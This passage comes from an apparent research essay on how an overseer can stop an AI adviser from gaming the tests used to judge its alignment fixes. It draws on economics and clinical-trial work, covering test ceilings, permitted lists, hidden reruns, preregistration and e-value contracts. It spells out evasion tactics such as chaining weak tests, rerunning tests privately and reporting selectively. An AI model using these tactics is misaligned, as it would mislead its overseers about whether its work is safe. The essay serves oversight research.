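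The adviser is exactly indifferent here, and the model assumes that it then does what suits the overseer. If it valued a fault-hiding fix at 1.1 instead of 1, it would slightly prefer to pass the fixes that should fail, and the overseer's gain would drop back to 0. The overseer can allow for this by deliberately choosing a ceiling that lets some fault-hiding fixes pass. If a third of them pass, useless models outnumber hidden faults by three to two among the fixes that fail. The adviser then leaves the test alone as long as it values a fault-hiding fix at 1.5 or less, and the overseer gains 0.22.

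Ichihashi also found a method for choosing the best ceiling. If any ceiling helps, the best one is the test the overseer would choose if the overseer designed the test and the adviser made the decision. The method requires the overseer to know the adviser's payoffs, and it can fail when there are three possible decisions.

### Where a ceiling gains nothing

In the running example, no ceiling helps the overseer. Ichihashi proved that a ceiling cannot change the overseer's payoff if the adviser wants adoption whatever the truth. If the overseer gained anything from the evidence, a pass would leave it more confident than it needs to be to adopt a fix. The adviser could then turn a few fails into passes, and the overseer would still adopt every fix that passed. The adviser keeps doing this until the overseer gains nothing from the evidence.

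A second result, for advisers with other aims, is that a ceiling cannot help the overseer when there are only two possible truths and the adviser has a single best test. In that case, any test the adviser would leave unchanged is a noisier version of the one it would choose freely, so a ceiling can only remove information.

Ceilings can do more when fixes vary in how good or bad they are, as real ones do. In another of Ichihashi's examples, a fix's value to the overseer is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 2, and the adviser is partially aligned with a bonus of 2. Without a ceiling, the adviser passes every fix worth more than −2. These fixes are worth 0 on average, so the overseer gains nothing. Under the best ceiling, a test can show at most whether a fix is worth more than −1. Fixes below that line are worth −2 on average, which cancels the adviser's bonus, so it has no reason to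 pass them. The overseer gains 0.3, compared with 0.4 under full information.

A 40% quota would secure the whole 0.4 if the adviser could run any test. But the overseer would have to stick to the quota after seeing the evidence, whereas under a ceiling it can make whichever decision looks better.

A ceiling works only if the adviser has no other source of the forbidden information. In the three-truth example, an adviser that learned during training which fixes only hide the fault could pass exactly those. This is a serious weakness when the adviser built the fix itself. A ceiling can also slow later research, because people who don't know how a fix failed will find it harder to repair.

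### An alternative the adviser cannot see

A ceiling can help even against an adviser that always wants its fix adopted, if the adviser doesn't know how good the fix has to be. *Delegated Information Provision* (Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser, 2026) studies a decision-maker with an alternative whose value the adviser doesn't know. Here, the alternative could be a competing fix from another team. The overseer adopts the adviser's fix if its expected quality is higher than the alternative's value.

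In the worked example, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The adviser expects the alternative to be worth around 0.5 and thinks values near 0 or 1 are unlikely. If it can run any test it likes, it reveals the exact quality of every fix below 0.25 and gives all the others the same top grade. Fixes with that grade have an average quality of 0.625. The adviser leaves out the poorest fixes because they would lower this average too much.

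Suppose the overseer now forbids tests that can tell apart qualities between 0.19 and 0.27. The adviser would still benefit from giving the top grade to fixes just above 0.25, but it can't distinguish them from the rest of the band. It would have to give the top grade to the whole band, which isn't worthwhile because the average quality there is only 0.23, so the top grade now starts at 0.27.

The overseer loses little from the band because the fixes in it are nearly alike. Halving the band's width halves the number of fixes in it and roughly halves the overseer's error about each, so the loss falls to about a quarter. The gain comes from the top grade, which contains almost three quarters of all fixes and now has a slightly higher average. Halving the band's width only halves this gain, so the gain always exceeds the loss when the band is narrow enough. Bilotta and colleagues proved that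 some ceiling strictly helps the overseer in this setting.

In the resulting pattern, called *double censorship*, the test reveals the lowest qualities exactly, puts a middle band into one grade and everything above it into another. No ceiling can make the evidence better at every level of quality, because the adviser would blur any such test back to the one it prefers, so the overseer has to give up detail about middling fixes to learn more about good ones.

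In the example, the best band stretches from 0 to 1/3, so every fix gets one of two grades. The overseer only has to forbid distinctions below 1/3, because the adviser chooses to group the rest together. With this limit, the overseer's expected gain from being able to adopt the fix rises from 0.127 to 0.133. The gain would be 0.094 with no test and 0.150 with full information, so the limit recovers about a quarter of what the overseer loses when the adviser chooses tests freely. The adoption rate falls only slightly, from 52.6% to 51.9%.

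To set this ceiling, the overseer has to know how quality varies and what the adviser believes about the alternative. It also has to keep the alternative's value secret from the adviser. If the adviser knew that value, it would choose a test whose top grade corresponded to an average quality of exactly that value, and a ceiling would achieve nothing.

Full freedom can also be best when the adviser does especially well at two particular levels of expected quality. If it can design a test whose two grades match those levels exactly, a ceiling can only draw the grades closer together, which gives the overseer less information. More generally, Bilotta and colleagues found that a ceiling helps if an unrestricted adviser would reveal some range of qualities exactly but not all of them, provided the adviser's payoffs meet some technical conditions.

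### Requiring a minimum test

Floors are simpler to analyse. In the running example, suppose the adviser's evidence must be at least as informative as the 90/20 test, which passes 90% of working fixes and 20% of failing ones. The overseer then gains 0.13 per proposal, the same as when it published this test's result before the adviser acted. Any evidence the adviser adds gets a few more fixes adopted but doesn't raise the overseer's gain.

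The overseer does slightly better if it limits errors in the evidence as a whole. It could require that at most one in five failing fixes is adopted, counting every test the adviser adds. The adviser would then pass all 30 working fixes and 14 failing ones, and the overseer would gain 0.16.

A floor can also exclude useful tests. A test that passes half of the working fixes and no failing ones is worth 0.15, which is more than the minimum test is worth. But it isn't more informative than the minimum test, so it breaks the rule. If the best available test passes every working fix and 30% of failing ones, the floor excludes that test too, and the overseer misses a gain of 0.09. One remedy is to set the floor as a minimum expected gain, which the adviser can reach with any kind of test.

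Either way, the overseer has to know the tests' error rates. It could measure them by mixing fixes it knows are faulty with the real proposals. With 50 of these, it could estimate a pass rate of 20% to within about 11 percentage points. The estimate would be misleading if the adviser recognized the planted fixes, or if new fixes failed in ways the planted ones didn't. A floor slows research about as much as an imposed test, because every proposal has to go through a test that meets the standard, although the adviser can look for the quickest way to comply.

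### Getting round a list

A list of permitted tests takes less analysis to write, and it is close to current practice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, humans picked the benchmarks. But an adviser that may run several listed tests can combine them into a test that the overseer never approved.

Suppose the list contains two tests, both of which pass every working fix. The good test passes 20% of failing fixes, and the weak one passes about 65%. A fix that passes the weak test once has only a 40% chance of working, so the overseer would reject it. If the adviser may run only one test, it chooses the good one, and the overseer gains 0.16. If it may run more than one, it runs the weak test twice. Of the 70 failing fixes in a batch of 100, about 46 pass the first time and 30 pass both times, provided the errors in the two runs are independent. A fix that passes twice has a 50%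 chance of working. The overseer adopts 60 fixes and gains nothing, as if there were no list.

In *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments*, Ni, Shen and Tang (2023) worked out how much an adviser can achieve by choosing tests. Their adviser picks each test after seeing the results so far, and the overseer sees every result and updates correctly. If the adviser may run any test, its limit is the lowest concave curve over its payoff graph, where no test can raise its average payoff further. If the overseer restricts it to a list of permitted tests, the limit is the lowest curve over the graph on which no permitted test can raise the average, and this curve may be lower.

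The adviser loses nothing from the list if it can use a sequence of permitted tests to bring the overseer to the same beliefs that its ideal test would produce. After every result, the overseer must either hold one of those final beliefs or hold a belief from which the adviser can reach them with more permitted tests. In the example, the ideal test produces a belief of either 0% or 50%. The weak test moves the belief from 30% to either 0% or 40%. If the belief is now 40%, a second run moves it to either 0% or 50%.

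The steps don't have to fit exactly. If the weak test passed 60% of failing fixes, two runs would still get 55% of fixes adopted and leave the overseer with 0.05. Even if the only permitted test gives the right result just 60% of the time, the adviser can get up to 51% of fixes adopted by repeating the test on each fix and stopping as soon as passes outnumber fails by three.

The overseer can limit the number of tests per fix, which works only if the adviser registers every run. It can also refuse tests that are too weak to matter. For technical reasons, Ni and colleagues assume in part of their analysis that each test removes at least a fixed amount of uncertainty, which makes very long sequences unlikely. In the two-test example, banning tests that could not change the overseer's decision on their own would remove the weak test and restore the gain of 0.16.

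To write a safe list, the overseer has to consider how the tests combine and whether their errors are independent. A list also delays new tests, because each one has to be approved first. This delay matters more if designing evaluations becomes the bottleneck in alignment research, as Wen and colleagues expect.

### An adviser that searches among many candidates

An adviser may also try many candidate fixes and propose only the one it likes best. The overseer can respond by limiting which proposals it will accept. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, studied how much an overseer loses by leaving the search to someone with different aims. In their main model, the adviser examines a fixed number of candidates, all drawn from the same distribution. The overseer can verify the proposed candidate's value to it, but never sees the other candidates.

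They proved that a simple threshold secures, on average, at least half of what the overseer would get by examining the same number of candidates itself and taking the best. The overseer rejects any candidate below the threshold, which it sets at the median value of the best candidate, so that the best candidate has an even chance of exceeding it. (If some values are especially common, whether the overseer accepts a candidate exactly at the threshold may also matter.) The guarantee holds however much the adviser's preferences differ from the overseer's.

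The proof uses a *prophet inequality*, a result about how close a gambler can come to matching a prophet. The gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one, while the prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the best. In 1984, Ester Samuel-Cahn proved that a gambler using the median threshold gets at least half as much as the prophet on average, whatever the order of the prizes. An adviser that proposes its favourite acceptable candidate makes the same choice as a gambler who sees the candidates in the adviser's order of preference. The overseer therefore has the same guarantee whatever the adviser prefers.

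The factor of one half comes from adding two amounts. Half of the time, some candidate exceeds the threshold, and the overseer gets at least the threshold value. When only one candidate is acceptable, the adviser has no choice, so the overseer also gets that candidate's excess above the threshold. For any given candidate, the chance that all the others are unacceptable is at least one half. On average, the overseer therefore gets at least half of the threshold plus half of the total expected excess. If it did the search itself, it could get at most the full threshold plus the full expected excess.

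The table shows a case with ten candidates, each with a value to the overseer that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the overseer did the search itself, it would expect to get a value of 0.91.

| Lowest value the overseer accepts | Adviser prefers the candidates the overseer likes least | Adviser's preferences are unrelated to the overseer's |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.09 | 0.50 |
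| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.93 (the median rule) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The median rule achieves the half it guarantees, but here a threshold of 0.8 does much better, and an adviser with unrelated preferences does slightly better with no limit. The median rule is useful because it works for any distribution, including one where most of the value lies in a few rare successes. An overseer that knows the distribution well should calculate the best threshold for it.

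Kleinberg and Kleinberg also proved stronger guarantees for an adviser whose preferences are unrelated to the overseer's. With a suitable threshold, the overseer gets at least 63% of the value of doing the search themselves. If the overseer can also see how much the adviser likes the proposal, and sets a higher standard for proposals that the adviser likes more, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows.

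To set the basic threshold, the overseer has to know how candidates vary in value and how many the adviser tried, but not what the adviser wants. If the overseer applied the median rule for 100 candidates when the adviser had tried only ten, it would accept a proposal 7% of the time. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how hard the adviser searched is more important than knowing how much it likes the result. The overseer also has to be sure that the adviser would rather see an acceptable candidate adopted than none, because an adviser that wanted the search to fail could propose nothing.

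A version of the rule covers searches where each option costs something to investigate. Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that both sides know what each option would be worth if feasible, how likely it is to be feasible and how much it costs to find out. To score an option, the overseer divides its cost by its probability of being feasible and subtracts the result from its value. An option worth 1, with a 50% chance of being feasible and a cost of 0.1, would score 0.8. By accepting only options above a suitable score, the overseer secures at least half of what it could get from the best possible search, after costs.

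### When the adviser can test only some candidates

Computing power usually limits how many candidates the adviser can test. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extends the guarantee to cover such limits, as well as overseers that can adopt more than one candidate. In their model, candidates can have different prospects, which both sides know in advance.

If the adviser can test everything and the overseer adopts one candidate, the guarantee is again 50%. It falls to 25% if the overseer can adopt several, for example up to five in total or one from each category. If the adviser can test only a limited number and the overseer adopts one, the guarantee is about 32%.

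To get this 32%, the overseer lists in advance the candidates it is willing to consider, so the adviser has no reason to spend its budget on any others. A fixed list prevents anyone from choosing the next candidate based on earlier results, but a well-chosen list still keeps at least 63% of the value of a flexible search. The acceptance threshold then secures at least half of that.

A simple example shows how the overseer can lose nearly half the expected value. Suppose one fix is certainly worth 1, and a more ambitious one has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. An overseer that tested both would expect to get 1.9. Now suppose the adviser prefers the safe fix. If the overseer would accept either, the adviser proposes the safe one, which is worth 1. If the overseer refuses the safe fix, it has a 10% chance of getting 10, which is also worth 1 on average.

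The overseer can improve on this by sometimes refusing the safe fix at random. Suppose the adviser values the safe fix at 2 and a successful ambitious fix at 1. If the overseer accepts the safe fix 49% of the time, the adviser does better to propose the ambitious fix whenever it succeeds, and the overseer's expected payoff is 1.44. But if the adviser valued the safe fix 100 times as much as the ambitious one, the overseer would have to refuse the safe fix over 99% of the time and would gain almost nothing. Bechtel and Dughmi likewise found that randomizing helps a great deal in some cases but cannot raise the guarantee above one half in the worst case.

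### When the overseer cannot verify what it is offered

All of these guarantees assume that the overseer can verify what a proposal is worth. Bechtel and Dughmi think this is reasonable when a proposal comes with evidence that is easy to check, such as a job applicant's CV. It is much less reasonable for an alignment fix, because the overseer needs tests to find out whether the fix works.

A threshold on a test result is much weaker than one on the true value, because the adviser can search for candidates on which the test is wrong. Suppose the adviser tries ten fixes, each of which works with probability 0.3, and the overseer accepts anything that passes the 90/20 test. There is a 78% chance that at least one fix that doesn't work will pass, so an adviser that preferred such fixes could usually find one to propose.

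*Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reviews later work that drops this assumption. In a model by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, the overseer cannot verify values and can only decide beforehand which options to allow. No rule of this kind can guarantee the overseer any fixed share of the value they would get by searching themselves, though a simple one achieves at least a third of what the best such rule would. The guarantee of a fixed share also disappears if the overseer can verify values only through costly inspections, because the adviser may misreport when an inspection is unlikely.

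The overseer may not know how candidates vary in value either, especially for a new kind of fix. With a single adviser, no rule that ignores this distribution can guarantee the overseer any share of the value it would get by searching itself. Hajiaghayi and Shin suggest that the overseer either learn the distribution over repeated dealings with the same adviser or have several advisers compete. Competition can guarantee a fixed share without knowledge of the distribution if only the adviser whose proposal wins gets anything, and if the advisers have similar prospects and know enough about each other's candidates. Copies of one AI would have similar prospects, but they might not compete if each were content to see another's proposal win.

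## Guarding against repeated and unreported tests

The defences described so far mostly depend on the overseer knowing about every test the adviser runs. An adviser that can test in private could repeat a test until a fix passes and report only that pass. The reported result would be true, but it would be much weaker evidence for the fix than it seems.

Suppose that a test passes every effective fix and 5% of ineffective ones, and that errors in separate runs are independent. The chance that an ineffective fix passes at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five runs and 64% for 20. The table shows the effect on the running example if the adviser reports a pass whenever it gets one.

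| Runs per fix | Failing fixes that pass at least once | Overseer's gain if it assumes one run | Overseer's gain if it knows the number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 64% | −0.15 | 0 |

With 11 hidden runs, this strict test becomes as lenient as the 3/7 test that the adviser would have designed for itself. An overseer that permits only good tests therefore gets little protection if it can't tell how often the adviser runs them.

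Repeating a test helps the adviser only if the test's errors vary from run to run. If the test is always wrong about a particular fix, or always right, running it again gives the same result. But the adviser can often get another chance at a favourable error by changing the random seed, the wording of a prompt or the model that grades the answers.

### An overseer that suspects hidden runs

An overseer that suspects the adviser of repeating tests can give less weight to a reported pass. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, asked how far this suspicion limits the adviser. In their model, chance decides how many tests the adviser can run, and only the adviser learns the number. It designs the tests, runs them privately and chooses which results to disclose, along with the designs of those tests, but it cannot forge results.

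They found that, under fairly general conditions, the adviser can do as well as if it were bound to a single public test. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that it can run exactly one test, a one-in-four chance that it can run two, a one-in-eight chance that it can run three, and so on. In the running example, it can choose a test that passes every working fix and 3/11 (27%) of failing ones, run it as many times as it can, and disclose one pass if it gets any. Averaged over the possible numbers of runs, 3/7 of failing fixes pass at least once. A disclosed pass therefore leaves the overseer 50% confident that the fix works, and the overseer adopts 60% of fixes and gains 0, as in the basic model.

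If the overseer knew that the adviser had run this test only once, a pass would make it 61% confident. Because the adviser may have rerun the test, a pass makes it only 50% confident, and the adviser has chosen a stricter test to make up for this lower confidence. An overseer that correctly accounts for possible reruns is therefore no better or worse off than if the adviser had designed one public test.

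The result depends on two conditions. First, the overseer must have a reasonable response that the adviser likes no better than any decision it would get with a public test. Rejection is such a response whenever the adviser cares only about the decision. Second, the adviser must always be able to run at least one test. If it could not test one fix in ten, the overseer would reject those fixes, and the largest share of fixes the adviser could get adopted would fall from 60% to 54%.

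### When suspicion does limit the adviser

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion for the adviser in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. In their model, the adviser first runs a public test, then may run more tests in private and disclose only some of the results. The overseer doesn't know how many private tests the adviser can run. Their motivating example was drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval and conceal or delay the findings.

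One of the paper's examples has three decisions, which could be rejecting a fix, putting it on trial and deploying it. These are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the adviser, whether or not the fix works. The overseer will put a fix on trial once it is one-third confident that the fix works, and deploy it at two-thirds. If the prior probability that a fix works is 0.3 and all tests are public, the adviser's best test passes 90 of every 100 fixes, including the 30 that work. The overseer puts all 90 on trial, so the adviser's average payoff is 1.8 per fix tested.

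Now suppose there is an even chance that the adviser can run one more test in private. If it can, it has a reason to run a perfect test on each fix that passed and disclose the result only when the fix works, so that the overseer deploys it. Fixes that fail the private test would stay on trial. But the overseer can anticipate this, so when it hears nothing more about a fix, its confidence in that fix drops below one-third and it rejects it. The original plan therefore no longer works.

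Under Dai and colleagues' formula, the adviser can now get at most 1.575. It can get this much with evidence that leads the overseer to deploy 22.5% of fixes, two-thirds of which work, and put another 45% on trial, one-third of which work. The overseer is better off than before, because it is now confident enough in some fixes to gain by using them. The possibility of hidden tests cuts the adviser's gain from designing the tests, rather than revealing everything, by a quarter.

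The general condition concerns what the adviser would like to reveal after running its best public test. Dai and colleagues call a belief *non-credible* if the adviser would gain by proving one of the possibilities that the belief leaves open. Being one-third confident in a fix is non-credible in this example, because the adviser would gain by proving that the fix works. If the best public test leads to such a belief, and the overseer's uncertainty is spread over enough possible numbers of hidden tests, the adviser falls short of its public payoff. (The theorem covers cases where the adviser always prefers a "higher" decision and a better truth makes higher decisions more attractive to the overseer.)

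In the running example, the adviser's best public test never leads to a non-credible belief. It leaves the overseer either 50% confident in a fix or certain that the fix fails. The overseer already adopts a fix that has a 50% chance of working, so the adviser would gain nothing by proving that it works. No further test could get a fix adopted once the overseer is certain it fails. Both papers therefore imply that the adviser can still get 60% of fixes adopted.

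The two papers disagree about the example with three decisions because they make different assumptions about how the overseer responds to a disclosure it did not expect. Arieli and Stewart let the overseer believe anything after such a disclosure, even that a fix might fail when the disclosure proves that it works. The adviser then has no reason to disclose the proof, so its original plan still works. Dai and colleagues require the overseer to rule out whatever the evidence rules out. Dai and colleagues' assumption seems better for an overseer that reads what it receives, so uncertainty about hidden tests probably does limit an adviser when there are more than two possible decisions.

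This uncertainty disappears if the overseer knows how many private tests the adviser can run. The adviser can then use up its allowance on worthless tests and disclose them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. It gets its full public payoff in every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing its own part). A complete log of tests would have much the same effect, returning the overseer to the basic model, where it gains nothing if the adviser designs the test. Logging therefore protects the overseer from being misled about a test, but the overseer needs some control over the test to gain anything from it.

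### Registering a test before running it

The overseer can require the adviser to register each test before running it. Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, consider an analyst who wants a favourable decision and knows things the decision-maker does not, such as which experiments are likely to succeed. If the analyst recommends a method of analysis after seeing the data, they will recommend whichever one gives the most favourable result, but if they have to choose beforehand, they have a reason to use their knowledge to pick a good method.

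In their example, an analyst tries to measure the same effect at two sites. The first experiment has a 90% chance of producing a result, and the second 50%. The decision-maker cannot tell whether a missing result was hidden or never existed. The table compares four ways of judging the evidence with a standard 5% significance test. The last column assumes a real effect twice as large as the standard error of one experiment.

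| Decision-maker's rule | Chance of accepting when there is no effect | Chance of accepting a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the reported results as complete | 7.5% | 73% |
| Accept only if the analyst reports both results | 2.3% | 40% |
| Use only the first experiment | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the analyst register a test in advance | 4.8% | 72% |

The first rule fails because an analyst with two results can report either or both, depending on what looks best. In that case, the false-acceptance rate rises to about 11%. The second rule prevents this selection, but when one experiment produces no result, it wastes the evidence from the other. Under the last rule, an analyst who knows in advance which results will be available registers the best test for them. The decision-maker then detects almost as many real effects as under the first rule and keeps the false-acceptance rate below 5%.

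Kasy and Spiess proved that the best rule for a hypothesis test lets the analyst choose any valid test before seeing the data. Under this rule, the decision-maker then applies that test and assumes the worst about any result the analyst planned to use but did not report. An overseer could do the same by counting every registered run with a missing result as a fail. This would penalise an adviser whose run crashed for innocent reasons, but the adviser could allow for crashes in its plan.

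### Registration for experiments on AI

Registration may matter more for AI experiments than for most research on people, because AI experiments are so easy to rerun. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that running another version of an experiment on an AI agent can take seconds and cost pennies. A researcher also has to choose a model, the wording of the prompts, the sampling settings, what to do when the model refuses to answer and how to score its answers. Experiments on people involve many choices too, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try them all.

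Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with a simulated study of anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The study had 2,430 versions, which differed in choices such as model family, system prompt and treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as evidence that the finding was robust.

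On Vaccaro's proposed registration form, researchers would give exact model versions and settings, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. If another model does the scoring, they would also have to register that model and its instructions. They would also report earlier trials, including how many prompts they tried before choosing one. If a researcher tried 15, the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result, although trying that many is not necessarily wrong.

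An overseer may be able to enforce full reporting of tests better than a scientific journal can. If the adviser works only on computers that the overseer controls, software can record every run, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on the adviser to report them. The log has to include informal runs as well as official ones. Otherwise the adviser could try a test 20 times while "debugging" it and register only the version and settings that gave the result it wanted. The log would still miss anything the adviser ran elsewhere, and it would not show how well the adviser could predict a result without running the test.

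### What happened when drug trials were registered

The best evidence on how well registration works comes from medicine. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics that had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

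Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. That is about half the average difference of 0.35 between a drug and the placebo or weakest drug in its trial. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials could account for roughly 50% to 90% of this sponsorship effect, depending on how many there were. The upper figure assumes companies ran four trials for every one in the data. Observable features of trial design, such as dosage, length and patients' age, accounted for about 4%, though the margin of error ran from −38% to 45%.

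These figures may understate how much choosing tests matters relative to hiding results. Oostrom compared trials of the same pairs of drugs, which removes one of a sponsor's most important choices, the competitor to test against. Sponsors tended to choose weaker competitors, whose effectiveness was 0.13 standard deviations lower on average. The sponsorship effect of 0.17 leaves out any advantage they gained from this.

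In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began requiring trials to be registered before the first patient enrolled. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to then and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant difference. In a direct comparison, the effect was 0.19 among unregistered trials and zero among registered ones, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Other changes, including a 2007 US law that required many trials to report their results, may explain part of the decline.

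Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found an even sharper change in large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

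Hidden trials are an unlikely explanation here, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin think that registration stopped researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the data. In support of this, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers might have presented as the main result before registration. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of registration from other possible causes, such as new heart drugs becoming less effective.

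Other comparisons suggest the same. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable findings in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) reports a jump in the number of results just above the 5% significance threshold in unregistered drug trials. Researchers who choose to register may be more careful in other ways, so neither comparison shows how much registration itself changes behaviour.

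Registration also does little if nobody enforces reporting. Oostrom found results for only 23% of a set of antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 41% of trials legally required to report in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year. As of 2020, US regulators had fined no one for failing to report, according to Oostrom. An overseer is in a stronger position than these regulators because it can refuse to adopt a fix until the adviser has accounted for every registered run.

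### Keeping unexpected discoveries

Registration can slow research by discouraging people from following up surprises. If some of the 12 heart trials with other significant results found real benefits, a rule that counted only the registered outcome would have missed them. Writing a detailed plan also takes time. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, describe one economics experiment whose plan ran to 31 pages and still could not cover every contingency. An AI adviser can probably write such plans quickly, but it can't foresee every result either.

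Sarfati and Vilfort suggest a way to use unplanned findings without taking them at face value. Researchers state which results would have led them to report the extra finding, then correct their statistics for that condition. Suppose a researcher reports an extra result only if it passes a 5% test. Readers will then see only results that passed, even if there is no effect, so passing is not evidence by itself. To be significant at 5% after the correction, the result must pass a test with a false-pass rate of 0.25%, which is 5% of 5%.

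No correction is needed if the reason for the extra analysis was unrelated to the data, such as a mistake in the original plan. This gives a biased adviser a reason to claim that all its unplanned results arose this way. Sarfati and Vilfort assume a researcher who wants to find the truth, although they also suggest that journals could set a standard cutoff for unplanned findings. An overseer could do the same and apply the correction to every unplanned result, or treat such results as reasons to run a new, registered test.

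### Making a bad fix not worth testing

Another approach is to make the adviser pay for its tests, so that it loses by testing a fix it knows doesn't work. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that must spend $10 million on a trial to get a drug approved. The trial leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones.

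If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to earn $5 million from the trial, which is less than the trial costs, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million and runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. The regulator can prevent this by cutting the false-pass rate to 0.5%, which reduces the expected reward to $5 million. In general, a company loses money by testing an ineffective product if the false-pass rate times the reward is less than the cost of the trial. When approval is worth $1 billion, that means a false-pass rate below 1%.

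Bates and colleagues extend this to rewards that vary with the strength of the evidence. They use *e-values*, an alternative to p-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is ineffective. It works like the payout from a $1 bet that the product is effective, with odds set so that the bettor cannot expect to profit if the product is ineffective. A large payout is therefore evidence that the product works. For a test with a 5% false-pass rate, a score of 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail is an e-value, because an ineffective product would score 5% of 20, or 1, on average.

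A company with an ineffective product can never expect to profit if, and only if, each reward equals the cost of the trial times an e-value. With a $10 million trial and the 5% test, the reward for a pass could be as high as $200 million. The regulator doesn't need to know how many products are effective or how much risk companies will tolerate.

This also removes the incentive to repeat trials secretly, as long as the company pays for every run, so the regulator doesn't need to know how many trials took place. Running the 5% test five times on an ineffective drug costs $50 million and gives the company a 23% chance of earning $200 million, which is worth about $45 million on average. If the company stopped at the first pass, it would spend less, but it would still only break even on average.

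A threshold that is too strict can also deter companies from testing good products. If the regulator lowered the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.5% without enlarging the trial, the chance of approving an effective drug would fall from 80% to about 46%. A company that would earn $20 million from approval would test an effective drug under the first rule but not under the second, because 46% of $20 million is less than the cost of the trial. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also count these lost products as errors. In their model, companies choose the size of a trial and pay for each patient, and they conclude that the best threshold depends on both costs and revenue. A single threshold for all alignment fixes would therefore tend to be too lenient for fixes the adviser strongly wants adopted and too strict for minor ones.

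### Experiments that can stop at any time

An adviser may also watch the data come in and stop when the results look good. An ordinary 5% test doesn't prevent this, because even a worthless fix will almost certainly pass at some point if the test is repeated after each new observation for long enough. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts to cover this case.

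They use an *e-process*, a running score that is a valid e-value whenever and for whatever reason the experiment stops. Suppose a failing fix passes each of a series of independent tasks with probability at most one half. The score starts at 1, and the overseer multiplies it by 1.4 after each pass and by 0.6 after each fail. For a failing fix, these multipliers average at most 1, so the adviser cannot expect to gain by choosing when to stop. A failing fix has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20. A fix that passes 80% of tasks would typically reach that score after about 18 tasks.

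Chugg and colleagues proved that a contract that pays the adviser at the end deters it from testing failing fixes, whatever its stopping strategy, if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. A contract can also pay in stages. The chance that a failing fix ever reaches a score of *a* is at most 1/*a*, so a payment *r* at that score costs at most *r*/*a* on average. With an entry cost of $10 million, the overseer could pay $40 million at a score of 10 and another $120 million at 20, because a failing fix would then earn the adviser at most 40/10 + 120/20 = $10 million on average, which only matches the entry cost. A promising fix could go into limited use early, recovering some of the research time that a fixed-length trial would take.

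In this version the adviser pays once to enter and nothing for each additional task. The guarantee therefore holds only if every task counts towards the score. If the adviser can abandon a bad run and return to a score of 1 without paying again, it can keep restarting until it gets a lucky run. A version by Bates and colleagues allows a charge for each round but requires the maximum number of rounds to be set in advance.

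### When runs cost the adviser nothing

Drug companies pay for their trials, but an AI adviser normally uses the laboratory's computers and may lose nothing by repeating a test. If so, any chance of a false pass makes it worthwhile for the adviser to test a fix that doesn't work. The highest false-pass rate that would deter it is its loss from a run divided by its reward for a pass. When the loss is zero, that rate is also zero, which no realistic test can achieve. A stricter threshold alone therefore can't solve the problem, and the overseer has to charge the adviser for runs or ration them.

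Suppose the adviser values adoption at 1, whether or not the fix works, and uses the 5% test from the start of this section. The overseer deducts 0.06 from the adviser's training reward for each run. A new fix has a 33.5% chance of passing, so the first run is worth the deduction. This test passes every working fix, so a fix that fails must be bad. Another run would have only a 5% chance of passing, which is too low to justify a second deduction. The adviser therefore stops after one run, and the overseer gets the full 0.265 even if it never sees the failed runs.

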